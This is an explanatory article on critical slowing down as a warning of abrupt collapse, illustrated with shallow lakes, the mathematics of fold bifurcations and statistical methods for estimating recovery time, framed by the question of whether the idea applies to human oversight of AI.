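# Slow recovery as a warning of collapse, and whether it applies to human oversight of AI

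## Why a system near a tipping point recovers slowly

Critical slowing down means that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears an abrupt collapse. Physicists found it in matter about to change phase. Ecologists, climate scientists and financial researchers have since looked for it in their own data, because abrupt collapses are hard to foresee by other means and often hard to reverse. People who oversee AI systems now ask whether it could warn them too, since oversight also depends on finding and correcting errors, and the amount of AI work can grow faster than the number of people checking it. If reviewers take longer and longer to correct mistakes, the delay may be a sign of coming collapse, or the reviewers may simply have more to do.

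### A lake that turned

Land reclamation created Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, in 1957. The lake covers 3,050 hectares and is 1.5 metres deep on average. For roughly its first ten years, the water was so clear that the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer. Stoneworts, large algae that grow on a lake bed much as plants do, formed extensive meadows. Meanwhile, phosphorus, a nutrient, flowed in from sewage works and from streams that drain farmland. In the late 1960s, with total phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre, the meadows disappeared from most of the lake. By the early 1970s they were gone, and year-round blooms of cyanobacteria had turned the water murky.

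*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) traces the lake's recovery. In 1979 water managers cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1. The blooms soon thinned, but the water stayed murky. The stoneworts came back only when phosphorus fell below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the concentration at which they had vanished. The whole lake did not clear until 1996, after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream, which stir up mud as they feed on the bottom.

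An equilibrium is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. A disturbance, which much of the literature calls a perturbation, is a push that moves the system away from that state. In the restored lake, clear water was the equilibrium, and the disturbance was the large-scale dredging and record rainfall that clouded it in 2002. The water was clear again from 2003, after the dredging ended.

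Restoring feedback returns a system to its earlier state by pushing against a displacement, and it pushes harder as the displacement grows. Reinforcing feedback enlarges the displacement that set it off. Shallow lakes have a lot of reinforcing feedback. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, explain that underwater plants take nutrients out of the water, hold the sediment down and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae. This clears the water, which gives the plants more light. If some plants are lost, the water darkens and more plants die. Once they are all gone, fish eat the unprotected water fleas and dig through the mud for food, which keeps the water murky.

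A tipping point is a level of some slowly changing condition past which a system moves to a different state, often abruptly. Here that condition is phosphorus, and the tipping point as it rose was around 0.20 milligrams. Phosphorus had to fall well below that level before the lake returned to its old state, an effect called hysteresis. Between about 0.10 and 0.20 milligrams, the lake could be either clear or murky, depending on its history.

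The figures are rough. Ibelings and colleagues had to infer plant cover in the 1960s from counts of the water birds that eat stoneworts, and they concede that field data alone cannot formally demonstrate cause and effect. Fishing also changed along with phosphorus, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.10 does not measure the effect of phosphorus alone. There was some warning of the collapse, since plant cover and clarity were already declining in the last few years before the switch. In shallow lakes generally, though, Scheffer and Carpenter's group found that clarity often seems hardly to respond to rising nutrients until the threshold has passed. Someone who watches only clarity may therefore learn very little in time to act on it.

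The same 2001 article contains a small model that shows where the slowness comes from. Let x be the unwanted thing, nutrients bound up in algae that make the water murky. Then

dx/dt = a − bx + r f(x).

The inflow of nutrients from outside is a. The term bx is removal, and it is a restoring feedback, because more x means more removal. The last term is recycling inside the lake, where f is a function that rises steeply around some threshold. It is a reinforcing feedback, because more x means more recycling. Now push x slightly above its equilibrium, by an amount d. Removal goes up by b·d and recycling by r f′(x)·d, where f′ is the steepness of f at that point, so the displacement shrinks at the rate

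k = b − r f′(x).

The recovery rate k is the rate at which a small displacement shrinks, and its inverse, 1/k, is the recovery time. As the inflow rises, the equilibrium moves towards the steep part of f, so k falls. Suppose removal works at a rate of 1 per year and the recycling slope has reached 0.9. Then k is 0.1, and the lake takes ten times as long to recover from a disturbance as it would with no recycling, even though removal is no slower. When the slope reaches 1, the two feedbacks cancel, the lake no longer recovers, and it tips.

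### The simplest fold

Few real systems come with an equation that anyone trusts. For the kind of tipping point that the lake illustrates this matters less than one might expect, because close to the point very different systems obey nearly the same mathematics. The type is a fold, also called a saddle-node bifurcation: a stable equilibrium and an unstable one approach each other, meet and vanish. Its simplest equation is

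dx/dt = μ − x².

Here x is the state of the system and μ is the remaining safety margin, which slowly changing conditions reduce towards zero. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses this equation, with random noise and adjustable constants added, to model the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north.

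To find the equilibria, set the right-hand side to zero. That gives x = √μ and x = −√μ. Now displace the system slightly from the first, so that x = √μ + d, and substitute:

dd/dt = μ − (√μ + d)² = −2√μ·d − d².

For a small displacement d² is negligible, and what remains is dd/dt = −2√μ·d. Its solution is d(t) = d(0)·exp(−2√μ·t), a displacement that decays smoothly to nothing. So √μ is a stable equilibrium, its recovery rate is k = 2√μ, and its recovery time is 1/(2√μ), the time in which a displacement shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size. The same calculation around −√μ gives a displacement that grows at the rate 2√μ, which makes that equilibrium unstable. When μ reaches zero the two merge, and for negative μ there is no equilibrium left, so x falls without limit. (In a lake it would fall until it reached the murky state, which this equation leaves out.)

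| Margin μ | Stable equilibrium √μ | Recovery rate k = 2√μ | Recovery time 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |

Critical slowing down is the fall of the recovery rate k towards zero. The system is like a ball in a valley, where the valley floor is the stable equilibrium, the lip is the unstable one, and the curvature of the floor is the recovery rate. The flatter the floor, the more slowly the ball rolls back. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) illustrates this for the fold, with a valley that grows shallower and flatter until floor and lip coincide.

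In this model, the distance from floor to lip is also 2√μ, the same as the recovery rate k. That distance is the size of the one-off push that would tip the system, so measuring it directly means tipping the system. The recovery rate is useful because it indicates the distance and can be measured with small, harmless pushes. The two are exactly equal only in toy equations like this one, but *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reports that in more realistic models they still rise and fall together, often nearly in a straight line.

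Because recovery time grows as 1/√μ, most of the increase comes close to the tipping point. When μ has fallen from 1 to 0.25, three quarters of the margin is gone, but the recovery time has only doubled. At μ = 0.01, with 99 per cent of the margin gone, it is ten times its starting value, and it grows from there to infinity over the last hundredth. The 2009 review gives a more hopeful account, in which slowing typically begins far from the tipping point and proceeds smoothly. Both descriptions are correct, but an observer with noisy data has to notice something like the doubling, because the larger increases come late.

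The square of the recovery rate, k² = 4μ, is proportional to μ. An observer who cannot see μ but can see conditions worsening at a steady pace could plot k² against time and extend the line to zero to estimate when the collapse will come. If k² has dropped from 4 to 1, the time left is a third of the time that drop took. This method works only for a fold, and only if the pace holds.

In the toy equation, watching the level of x would work as well as watching the recovery rate, because the two fall in step. In the table, the equilibrium drops from 1 to 0.1. But in a real system nobody knows the level at which the fold sits, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's version adds an unknown constant to the square root. The recovery rate reaches zero at the fold in any system and in any units.

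The square-root law has had at least one direct experimental test, in nerve cells. A resting neuron starts to fire once the current flowing into it passes a threshold, which is a tipping point. In *Critical Slowing Down Governs the Transition to Neuron Spiking*, Meisel, Klaus and colleagues (2015) recorded from single cells in slices of rat cortex while slowly raising the current. At regular intervals they added a brief pulse too weak to make the cell fire, and fitted an exponential curve to the voltage's recovery. Recovery slowed gradually at first and then more sharply near the threshold, and its rate fell in line with the square root of the remaining distance, as the mathematics of a fold requires. The experimenters had blocked signals from other cells, and they controlled both the approach to the threshold and the size of each pulse. Hardly any system outside a laboratory offers such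 conditions, so the result is good evidence for the mathematics but much weaker evidence about systems such as lakes.

### What slow recovery leaves in a record

Small shocks, such as those from weather, constantly disturb most systems, and slow recovery changes the resulting record. Researchers can therefore look for signs of slow recovery in an ocean current, even though they can't push it at regular intervals and time its return.

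Successive measurements grow more alike as a system nears a tipping point. In *Times are changing*, a doctoral thesis on tipping points, van der Bolt (2020) compares this to photographing a dancer every second. The pictures differ while the dancer moves wildly, then start to resemble each other as the dancer tires. Similarly, if a lake is sampled once a month, a storm it recovers from in a week will leave no trace in the next sample, but one it needs half a year to recover from will affect several samples in a row. Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the one before it. It is 0 when neighbouring values are unrelated and approaches 1 when each nearly repeats the last.

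The record also swings more widely. When recovery is slow, much of each shock's effect remains when the next shock arrives. The effects add up, and a few shocks in the same direction push the system far from its equilibrium. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, therefore rises even if the shocks are no stronger than before.

Both effects follow from the decay law. Over a sampling interval Δt a displacement shrinks to exp(−kΔt) of its size, and then new shocks are added at random. The part of each measurement that carries over from the previous one is thus exp(−kΔt), and that is the lag-1 autocorrelation. For the variance, call the strength of the shocks σ. Shocks add σ² to the variance in every unit of time, while recovery removes it at 2k times its current value. The two balance when the variance equals σ²/(2k). For the four cases above, with Δt = 1:

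| Margin μ | Recovery rate k | Lag-1 autocorrelation exp(−kΔt) | Variance σ²/(2k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 σ² |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 σ² |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.25 σ² |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 σ² |

An early warning signal is a measurable change of this sort that someone takes as a sign that a tipping point is near. It has to be a change, because a single value of the autocorrelation means almost nothing. Sampling the safest system in the table ten times as often would raise its autocorrelation to 0.82, the same as that of the most endangered one. The 2009 review therefore advises reading these signals as trends rather than absolute values. The variance has a different weakness, because it depends on σ and so rises during a run of stormier years even in a healthy lake.

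The formulas also assume that the swings stay small compared with the distance to the lip, which is 0.2 at μ = 0.01. With σ = 0.01, the typical swing there is about 0.016. With σ = 0.1, it would be 0.16, and the system would probably have tipped before μ got that low.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues show both effects in a simulation of a population that grows until it fills its habitat while people harvest part of it. They ran the model twice under small random shocks, once with the maximum harvest rate at 1 and once at 2.6, where the population is close to collapse. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.016 in the first run to 0.091 in the second, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90. The correlation rose by a much smaller proportion than the standard deviation, but it cannot exceed 1 and was already near that limit.

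Autocorrelation and variance need not rise together. A system with several interacting parts can recover slowly in one direction and quickly in another, so both signals depend on the direction of the shocks. *Critical Fluctuations in Cortical Models Near Instability* reports that in models of the brain's cortex, changing the direction of the incoming noise can make autocorrelation rise while variance falls. Van der Bolt points out that the theory assumes conditions change slowly compared with the system's own speed, so that the system stays near equilibrium, and that most theoretical work assumes each shock is unrelated to the last. Climate often violates the second assumption, since a warm month in the ocean tends to follow another warm month. Some of that persistence then appears in records of the systems that climate disturbs, and an observer could mistake it for slow recovery.

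### Where the idea came from

The word "critical" comes from the physics of phase transitions, where a magnet's critical point is the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. As the magnet is heated towards that point, small fluctuations in its magnetisation take longer and longer to die out.

In ecology, Wissel proved in 1984 that the recovery rate falls to zero at a threshold in any model built from continuous differential equations. *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) outlines the proof. On one side of the threshold, the equilibrium attracts nearby states. At the threshold it neither attracts nor repels them, so the recovery rate is zero. Because the rate varies continuously, it must pass through every small value as the system approaches the threshold. Wissel suggested that ecologists extrapolate measured return times to forecast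 where a threshold lies. He proposed harvesting experiments to check the method, and early trials with rotifers, microscopic water animals, agreed well with the theory.

Ecologists were slow to take this up. As late as 2001, Scheffer and Carpenter's group wrote that such shifts typically come unannounced and that early warning signals are difficult to obtain. Six years later, van Nes and Scheffer studied six ecological models, including models of grazing, nutrient recycling and plants in shallow lakes. Three of the six have a fold. In the other three, two equilibria cross and exchange stability, which in most ecological models means that a species dies out. The recovery rate fell smoothly to zero as the threshold came near. They also cautioned that slowing precedes some thresholds at which nothing collapses, which people who quote the result tend to leave out.

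The 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues turned a result about models into a research programme. It described slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance as three signals that researchers could look for in almost any system, and collected early hints of them from past climates, fish stocks, epileptic seizures and markets. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that the proof of critical slowing down at real tipping points then came from controlled experiments with lasers and neurons, and that it was still an open question whether systems as complicated as a climate or an ecosystem would show the same signals.

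## Which collapses give this warning and which do not

Not every collapse resembles a fold. Some systems recover from small disturbances as fast as ever until they collapse, so there is no slowdown to measure beforehand. Anyone who wants to use slow recovery as a warning should first ask how the system could fail.

Some collapses happen because slowly changing conditions carry the system through a bifurcation, a point at which equilibria appear, vanish or change from stable to unstable. In others, the system leaves an equilibrium that is still stable.

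### Collapses through a bifurcation

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, compared several routes in small ecological models. They started with a pasture on which animals graze:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1).

V is the amount of vegetation, K the most the land can carry, and c the grazing pressure. With K = 10, the model has a fold. As c rises from 1 to 2.6, vegetation declines from 8.9 to 4.8. It then crashes to 0.4 and does not recover until c falls below 1.8. The vegetation level alone does not show that 4.8 is the last safe value, so slow recovery is most useful as a warning here.

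Suppose instead that the animals eat a fixed share of the plants, so that the last term becomes cV. Vegetation then settles at 10(1 − c) and recovers at the rate 1 − c. Both reach zero at c = 1, where the shrinking equilibrium meets the state with no plants. This is a transcritical bifurcation, in which the two equilibria exchange stability, and it occurs in half of van Nes and Scheffer's models. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports one in each of three models of honeybee colonies, where the colony dwindles to nothing as more foraging bees die. Recovery slows before this kind of collapse, but the slowing adds little warning because anyone who can count the plants or the bees will see their number heading for zero.

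A Hopf bifurcation is the onset of oscillation. Algae and the tiny animals that eat them can live side by side in steady numbers, but if the water becomes rich enough in nutrients, both populations start to cycle. Shortly before that point, a disturbed population swings above and below its steady level, and the swings take longer and longer to die away. Recovery slows in the same way whether the cycles then start small or the system jumps to a distant state.

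The usual measurement, lag-1 autocorrelation, can miss this slowing. In the simplest case, the correlation between two measurements a time Δt apart is exp(−kΔt)·cos(ωΔt), where ω sets the speed of the swings. With four samples per cycle, the cosine is zero, and so is the autocorrelation, however small k has become. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, note that the standard one-variable fit cannot represent a Hopf bifurcation. Fitting several variables together can represent one, but it takes more data. The swings themselves are often easier to detect than the slowing.

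### Collapses from an equilibrium that is still stable

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, show a very simple model of the Earth's temperature collapsing in different ways. In one run, they held conditions constant and added random noise. The temperature fluctuated around its equilibrium, then jumped away from it. Because conditions had not changed, neither had the recovery rate, so there was no trend to find. Du Plessis and colleagues think the best anyone can do for events like this is estimate a probability. Their example is a glacial lake that drains after extreme rain.

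Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) stress in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that real collapses usually mix several causes. The mixture of noise and worsening conditions is particularly awkward because a modest change in recovery time can accompany an enormous change in the danger. In the fold equation, with margin μ, the ball has to climb a height of (4/3)μ^(3/2) to leave its valley. The average wait until random shocks carry it out grows roughly as exp(2 × height/σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise. When μ falls from 1 to 0.25, the recovery time doubles while the height drops to an eighth. With σ = 0.3, the average wait shortens by a factor of nearly a hundred billion, to about 250 time units. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) argue on these grounds in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* that researchers should measure loss of recovery and risk of a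 jump separately.

Conditions can also change too fast for a system to keep up. Fang and colleagues shifted two constants of their temperature model together, so that the stable and unstable equilibria both moved upwards without ever meeting. The stable equilibrium rose from about 292 to 303 kelvin, and the unstable one from 281 to 294. The unstable equilibrium therefore ended up above the stable one's starting point, leaving a temperature that had barely moved on the wrong side of it. The temperature kept up when the shift rate was 0.16 in the model's units, but tipped at 0.18. The critical rate was about 0.175.

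Hastings and colleagues give the "compost bomb" as an example of this route. Microbes warm peaty soil as they break it down. If the air warms slowly, the extra heat escapes, but if it warms quickly, the heat builds up and causes runaway warming. Slow recovery gives no warning here, because the equilibrium stays stable throughout. An observer instead needs to know how fast conditions are about to change. Conversely, conditions may cross a tipping point and return so quickly that the system never tips.

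Finally, a single large blow can knock a system out of its valley. The asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago did this, and nobody could have foreseen it by studying how ecosystems recovered from droughts. Cyclones do the same to coral reefs. Recovery time matters when blows come in series, because a blow too weak to tip the system alone may do so if the system has not recovered from the previous one. So a reef that recovers slowly is in more danger from the next cyclone, but its recovery time does not show when that cyclone will come.

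### Signals with no collapse after them

Kéfi and colleagues also lowered K in their pasture model, which makes the collapse gentler. At K = 5.2, vegetation drops steeply but without a jump, and variance and autocorrelation rise much as they do before a fold. At K = 2, there is no bifurcation, and vegetation thins out as grazing increases. Both signals still rise, though less steeply.

In the equation with K = 2, an ungrazed pasture recovers at a rate of 1. The rate falls to 0.5 at c = 1, when half the vegetation has gone, and rises to 0.85 at c = 3. The recovery time therefore doubles and then shortens, and no collapse follows. In the fold equation, the same doubling meant that three quarters of the safety margin had gone.

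Kéfi and colleagues conclude that slowing down shows a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not what will happen next. To tell whether a collapse is possible, an observer needs other evidence, such as abrupt changes in the past, records that cluster around two separate levels, or a known reinforcing feedback. All of these require knowing the system well, which makes the warning less appealing, since it was supposed to work without a detailed model.

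Variance and autocorrelation can rise even when recovery is not slowing down. In the linked system dx/dt = −x + κy and dy/dt = −2y, the recovery rates are 1 and 2 whatever the value of κ. But a push of size 1 to y drives x up to κ/4 away from its equilibrium before both settle, so x swings more widely as κ grows. When Chekroun and Lucarini slowly strengthened the link in a system of this kind, the variance rose about a thousandfold and the lag-1 autocorrelation reached 0.9997, although the recovery rates did not change. This was a stronger apparent warning than a real approach to a fold produces.

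### Four conditions

The method depends on four conditions, set out by Du Plessis and colleagues, that its users often leave unstated. First, the collapse must come from slow passage through a bifurcation at which a stable equilibrium loses its stability. Second, the noise must be simple and weak. Third, there must be enough good data, sampled often enough. Fourth, the forcing, meaning the outside conditions that push the system, must change slowly and with a consistent trend while the system is close enough to the bifurcation for a simple equation, such as the fold's, to describe it.

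Noise-driven jumps, rapid change and large blows all violate the condition of slow passage. A system that responds slowly can also violate it, because the change must be slow relative to the system's response. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated a harvested population that collapses at a fold, and varied how quickly it responds. Every run ended in collapse, and they analysed the last 2,500 measurements before it, far more than most real records contain. They counted a warning if the upward trend in a signal was stronger than in 97.5 per cent of artificial records with the same overall pattern of fluctuation. About 95 per cent of runs gave a warning in the fastest systems, compared with about 40 per cent in systems that responded at a fifth of that speed.

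Raising the harvest more quickly had a similar effect. When it rose eight times faster, the share of runs with a warning fell from 100 per cent to between 60 and 70 per cent, partly because there was less time to take measurements. Van der Bolt and colleagues therefore doubt that today's records can reveal loss of resilience in slow parts of the climate such as ice sheets. However, a slow system that has just passed its tipping point may still give people time to reverse the conditions and prevent collapse.

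If the noise is strong, the system jumps well before the signals have grown. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) calculate in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* that noise in which each shock resembles the last makes the variance climb faster on the way to a fold. But an observer then needs a longer record for each estimate of the variance, so the slower rise under noise with independent shocks may still be easier to detect.

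Even a long, clean record fails if it is a record of the wrong quantity. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a system with many parts in which only one combination of them, X, is heading for a fold. What people can measure is usually a mixture of X and some steady fluctuation Y that has nothing to do with the collapse. The variance of the mixture is

s²/(4√μ) + u²/(2β),

where s and u are the strengths with which shocks to X and Y reach the record, and β is the recovery rate of Y. The first term grows without limit as μ approaches zero, so the signal always appears in the end. Until then, the second term can hide it.

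Suppose an observer starts watching at μ = 0.5 and raises the alarm when the variance has risen by half, with β = 1. The alarm then comes at these points:

| Strength of Y relative to X (u/s) | Margin left at the alarm | Margin the observer would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 21% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 44% |

The last column shows what someone would calculate if they mistook the record for X itself. In the bottom row, all but the weakest shocks would have tipped the system long before the alarm. A missing signal is therefore poor evidence of safety, and a signal that appears may make the collapse look further off than it is.

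The condition on forcing matters most for predicting when a collapse will happen. Du Plessis and colleagues describe several ways an extrapolated trend can go wrong. The forcing may reverse or suddenly speed up, a different part of the system may become the slowest to recover and abruptly change the trend, or a small tipping point may come before the large one. The predicted date also depends on the type of bifurcation. Suppose the recovery rate k has fallen from 1 to 0.5 in ten years of steadily worsening conditions. Near a fold, k² falls in a straight line, and extending that line puts the collapse a little over three years away. Near a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation, k itself falls in a straight line, which puts the collapse ten years away.

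It is often unclear how to check these conditions, and Du Plessis and colleagues know of no accepted way to estimate the probability that they hold. A calculated margin of error assumes that they do, so it leaves out any uncertainty about the conditions themselves.

### Three questions to ask first

Proverbio and colleagues propose three questions to ask of a system before trusting the signal.

A map of which parts of a system strengthen or weaken which others is sometimes enough, even without numbers, for a first answer to whether the system can tip in this way. If the map shows that the system is stable however strong the links are, there is no need to look for an abrupt shift. Proverbio and colleagues tried this on a published map of the influences on a single bee's health, including parasites, toxins and cold. The map contained reinforcing loops, so they could not rule out an abrupt collapse.

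Researchers cannot detect slow recovery in a single bee with the measurements available, because every reliable way of measuring its health involves killing it.

To help predict collapse, the signal has to appear early enough to act on, and more often in systems that go on to collapse than in those that survive. It should also improve on what people can learn from watching the system's ordinary state. In temperature records from whole hives, variance and autocorrelation separated colonies that collapsed from those that survived about as well as guessing, and the falling average temperature did slightly better.

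## How to measure recovery time

An observer can find the recovery rate k actively, by disturbing the system slightly and timing its return, or passively, by working out k from how the system responds to disturbances that happen on their own. The active method gives a cleaner measurement, but the passive method is far more common because most systems are too large or too valuable to disturb deliberately.

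### Disturbing the system on purpose

To find how fast the algae in a pond recover, an ecologist measures their usual level, filters out a small share of them, and then measures each day how far the level still is from normal. If this displacement shrinks exponentially, its logarithm falls along a straight line, and the steepness of that line is k. If the displacement halves every 2 days, k = ln 2/2 = 0.35 per day. Months later, after more nutrients have washed in, she repeats the test and the displacement takes 4 days to halve. The rate k is then 0.17 per day, and the recovery time 1/k has doubled from 2.9 days to 5.8.

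The size of the push matters because recovery is exponential only after small displacements. In the fold equation, a system pushed a tenth of the way to the threshold for collapse has an initial recovery rate 10 per cent lower than the exponential law predicts, and one pushed halfway recovers at half the predicted rate. Using the same push every time makes the slowing look worse than it is, because the distance to the threshold shrinks as the margin μ falls. A push of 0.1 covers 5 per cent of that distance when μ is 1 and 25 per cent when μ is 0.04.

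If the push is very small, measurement error can hide the slowing. Suppose she displaces the algae by 10 units and each measurement is off by about 1 unit. After 4 days, 2.5 units of the displacement remain at the first test and 5 at the second. She would calculate recovery rates of 0.35 ± 0.10 and 0.17 ± 0.06 per day, where the margins are one standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. The difference between the tests is only one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Four pushes at each test would halve the errors and make the slowing fairly clear.

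She has to choose which part of the return to fit. The early part stands out best from the noise, but the displacement is largest then, and the parts of the pond that recover quickly are still mixed in with the slow part that matters. The late part is closer to a pure exponential but harder to distinguish from the noise. She also has to let one disturbance fade before starting the next. After three recovery times, 5 per cent of it remains, so she would wait 9 days at the first test and 17 at the second. If she waited only 9 days at the second test, a fifth of each displacement would remain when she made the next push.

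Researchers can measure recovery time by deliberately disturbing a system and timing its return to normal. Because they know when each disturbance happened and how big it was, they can't mistake a year of unusually frequent or large disturbances for slow recovery. Experimenters have used this method on neurons, whole lakes and laboratory populations, and an organisation could use it on its own reviewers by planting errors in the work they check. The method takes effort and carries some risk, because the largest disturbance a system can safely absorb shrinks as it nears collapse.

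### Reading recovery from a record

The passive procedure uses a record of the undisturbed system, such as one measurement a day. The first step is to remove the trend. In a rising record, neighbouring values resemble each other simply because both are low early on and high later. For example, adding a steady rise of 3 units across a record of independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1 raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, written φ, from 0 to about 0.43.

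The usual way to remove a trend is to subtract a smoothed version of the record, such as a moving average. If the average is too wide, some of the trend remains. If it is too narrow, subtracting it also removes the slow fluctuations that are the signal. For example, subtracting a five-point moving average from two trendless records with true autocorrelations of 0.5 and 0.8 changes the measured values to about −0.10 and −0.02. The rise nearly vanishes, and neither negative value corresponds to any recovery rate.

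Next, the analyst slides a window along the detrended record and repeats the calculation at each position. The most common window is half the length of the record, according to Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*. A long window gives steadier estimates but flattens any trend, because it averages early conditions with late ones. A short one follows changes more closely but is noisier. With 1,000 measurements and a window of 500, there are 501 positions, but the record has room for only two windows that don't overlap. Neighbouring windows share 499 of their 500 measurements, which makes the resulting curve look smoother and more convincing than it should. Some newer methods do without a window. They treat φ as a quantity that drifts over time and estimate its whole path together with a range of other plausible paths, as Du Plessis and colleagues describe.

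Within each window, the analyst computes the variance and φ, then converts φ into a recovery rate with

k = −ln(φ)/Δt,

where Δt is the time between measurements. This is the decay law φ = exp(−kΔt) turned round. Daily measurements of the pond would give φ = 0.71 at first and 0.84 later, which convert back to 0.35 and 0.17 per day. The variance has no such conversion unless the strength of the shocks is known. It does offer a check, because if the shocks stay equally strong, halving k should double the variance. When φ rises and the variance doesn't, something other than slower recovery may be at work.

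The conversion assumes that one slow quantity dominates the record and that each shock is independent of earlier ones. If the shocks are correlated over time, an analyst can correct for this by modelling the correlation separately or by relating each measurement to several earlier ones instead of one. Both corrections need more data.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The standard error of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), where n is the number of measurements in the window. With 50 daily measurements, that gives 0.5 ± 0.12 or 0.8 ± 0.08. Converted to recovery rates, the ranges of one standard error each way are these:

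| Estimated φ | Range of φ | k per day | Range of k | Recovery time in days | Range of recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.69 | 0.47–0.97 | 1.4 | 1.0–2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.22 | 0.12–0.34 | 4.5 | 3.0–8.2 |

The true value falls outside such a range about one time in three. Although the recovery time in the table has tripled, the two values of φ differ by only about two standard errors of the difference. The doubling of the pond's recovery time is even harder to detect, because it moves φ only from 0.71 to 0.84. To bring that difference up to two standard errors, the ecologist would need about 180 daily measurements at each stage, and conditions would have to stay nearly constant during each of those half-years.

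Sampling more often improves the estimate of k only up to a point. As measurements get closer together, each adds less new information, and the relative error of k settles at about √(2/N), where N is the number of recovery times that the record spans. A record 50 recovery times long gives k to within about 20 per cent, whether it contains hundreds of measurements or millions. The pond at its second stage recovers in 5.8 days, so estimating its k that precisely takes almost ten months of data. A window that was long enough at the start may also be too short at the end, since it spans fewer recovery times as recovery slows.

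If the number of measurements is limited but time is not, the best interval between them is about 0.8 times the recovery time. At much longer intervals, φ stays near zero even when k changes.

Short windows also underestimate φ on average, by about (1 + 3φ)/n, where n is the number of measurements. With 50 measurements, a true φ of 0.8 is estimated at about 0.73 on average, which converts to a recovery rate of 0.31 per day instead of 0.22.

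None of this allows for measurement errors, which are unrelated from one reading to the next and so lower the estimate of φ. Suppose φ is really 0.8, and the instrument adds as much variance as the system's own fluctuations. The estimate will be 0.4. With a better instrument that halves the typical error, the estimate rises to 0.64, and the apparent recovery time roughly doubles although the system has not changed. Filling gaps with straight lines, smoothing, and merging records from different sources can also distort the estimate. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on every defensible version of the data to see how much the result changes. This seems the minimum for any record the analyst did not assemble.

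### Testing the trend

Kendall's τ is the standard measure of whether φ or the variance has risen. It is the share of all pairs of values in the series in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which the later value is lower. The series 0.50, 0.55, 0.53, 0.62, 0.70 has ten pairs, of which nine rise and one falls, so τ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A series that always rises has a τ of 1, and one with no trend has a τ near 0.

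The usual tables for judging τ assume independent values, but values from overlapping windows are not independent and can drift upwards for long stretches by chance. Analysts therefore make surrogates, which are artificial records that resemble the real one but have no approaching tipping point. The most common method treats the record as a sum of waves of different lengths, keeps the strength of each wave and randomises its starting point. The result has the same overall variance and autocorrelation as the original, but nothing that would make either rise over time.

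The analyst then runs the same calculation on each surrogate, using the same windows. If 30 of 1,000 surrogates have a stronger upward trend than the real record, the P-value is 0.03. Delecroix and colleagues, like most researchers, treat a trend as significant if its P-value is below 0.05.

Surrogates differ in which features of the original record they preserve. One alternative is to cut the record into blocks and draw from them at random, which preserves the order within each block. Another is to fit a simple equation in which each value depends on the last one or two, and use it to generate new records. Du Plessis and colleagues cite work suggesting that the second method may be better when the record has gaps or when such an equation describes the system well.

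A low P-value shows that a record with constant conditions would rarely produce so strong a trend. Many explanations besides a tipping point remain, such as stormier years or better instruments, because surrogates built on constant conditions do not include these changes.

Being able to choose among methods of analysis also raises the risk of a false warning. Three ways of detrending, three window lengths and two indicators make 18 analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 in a stable system would be 60 per cent. They are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. Reporting all 18 results helps readers judge how much a finding depends on the choice of method.

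### Measuring in short bursts

A long, regular record is often too expensive to collect, and people will not put up with the monitoring that some systems, such as a patient's mood, would require. Delecroix and colleagues asked whether a few short bursts of frequent measurement could replace a long record. They computed variance and autocorrelation within each burst, then tested whether the values rose from one burst to the next.

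They simulated the same kind of pasture that Kéfi and colleagues studied, with K = 10, and raised the grazing pressure c from 0.5 to 2.2 over 8,000 days. With all 8,000 daily measurements, the sliding window found a significant warning in all 100 runs. Then they cut the number of measurements to 1,000. Using only the last 1,000 days weakened both indicators, because grazing rose by just 0.21 in that time. Taking one measurement every eight days across the whole period mainly weakened the autocorrelation. According to the equation, the pasture's recovery time lengthens from about 1.1 days to 2.6, so at that spacing the true φ rises only from 0.00 to 0.05.

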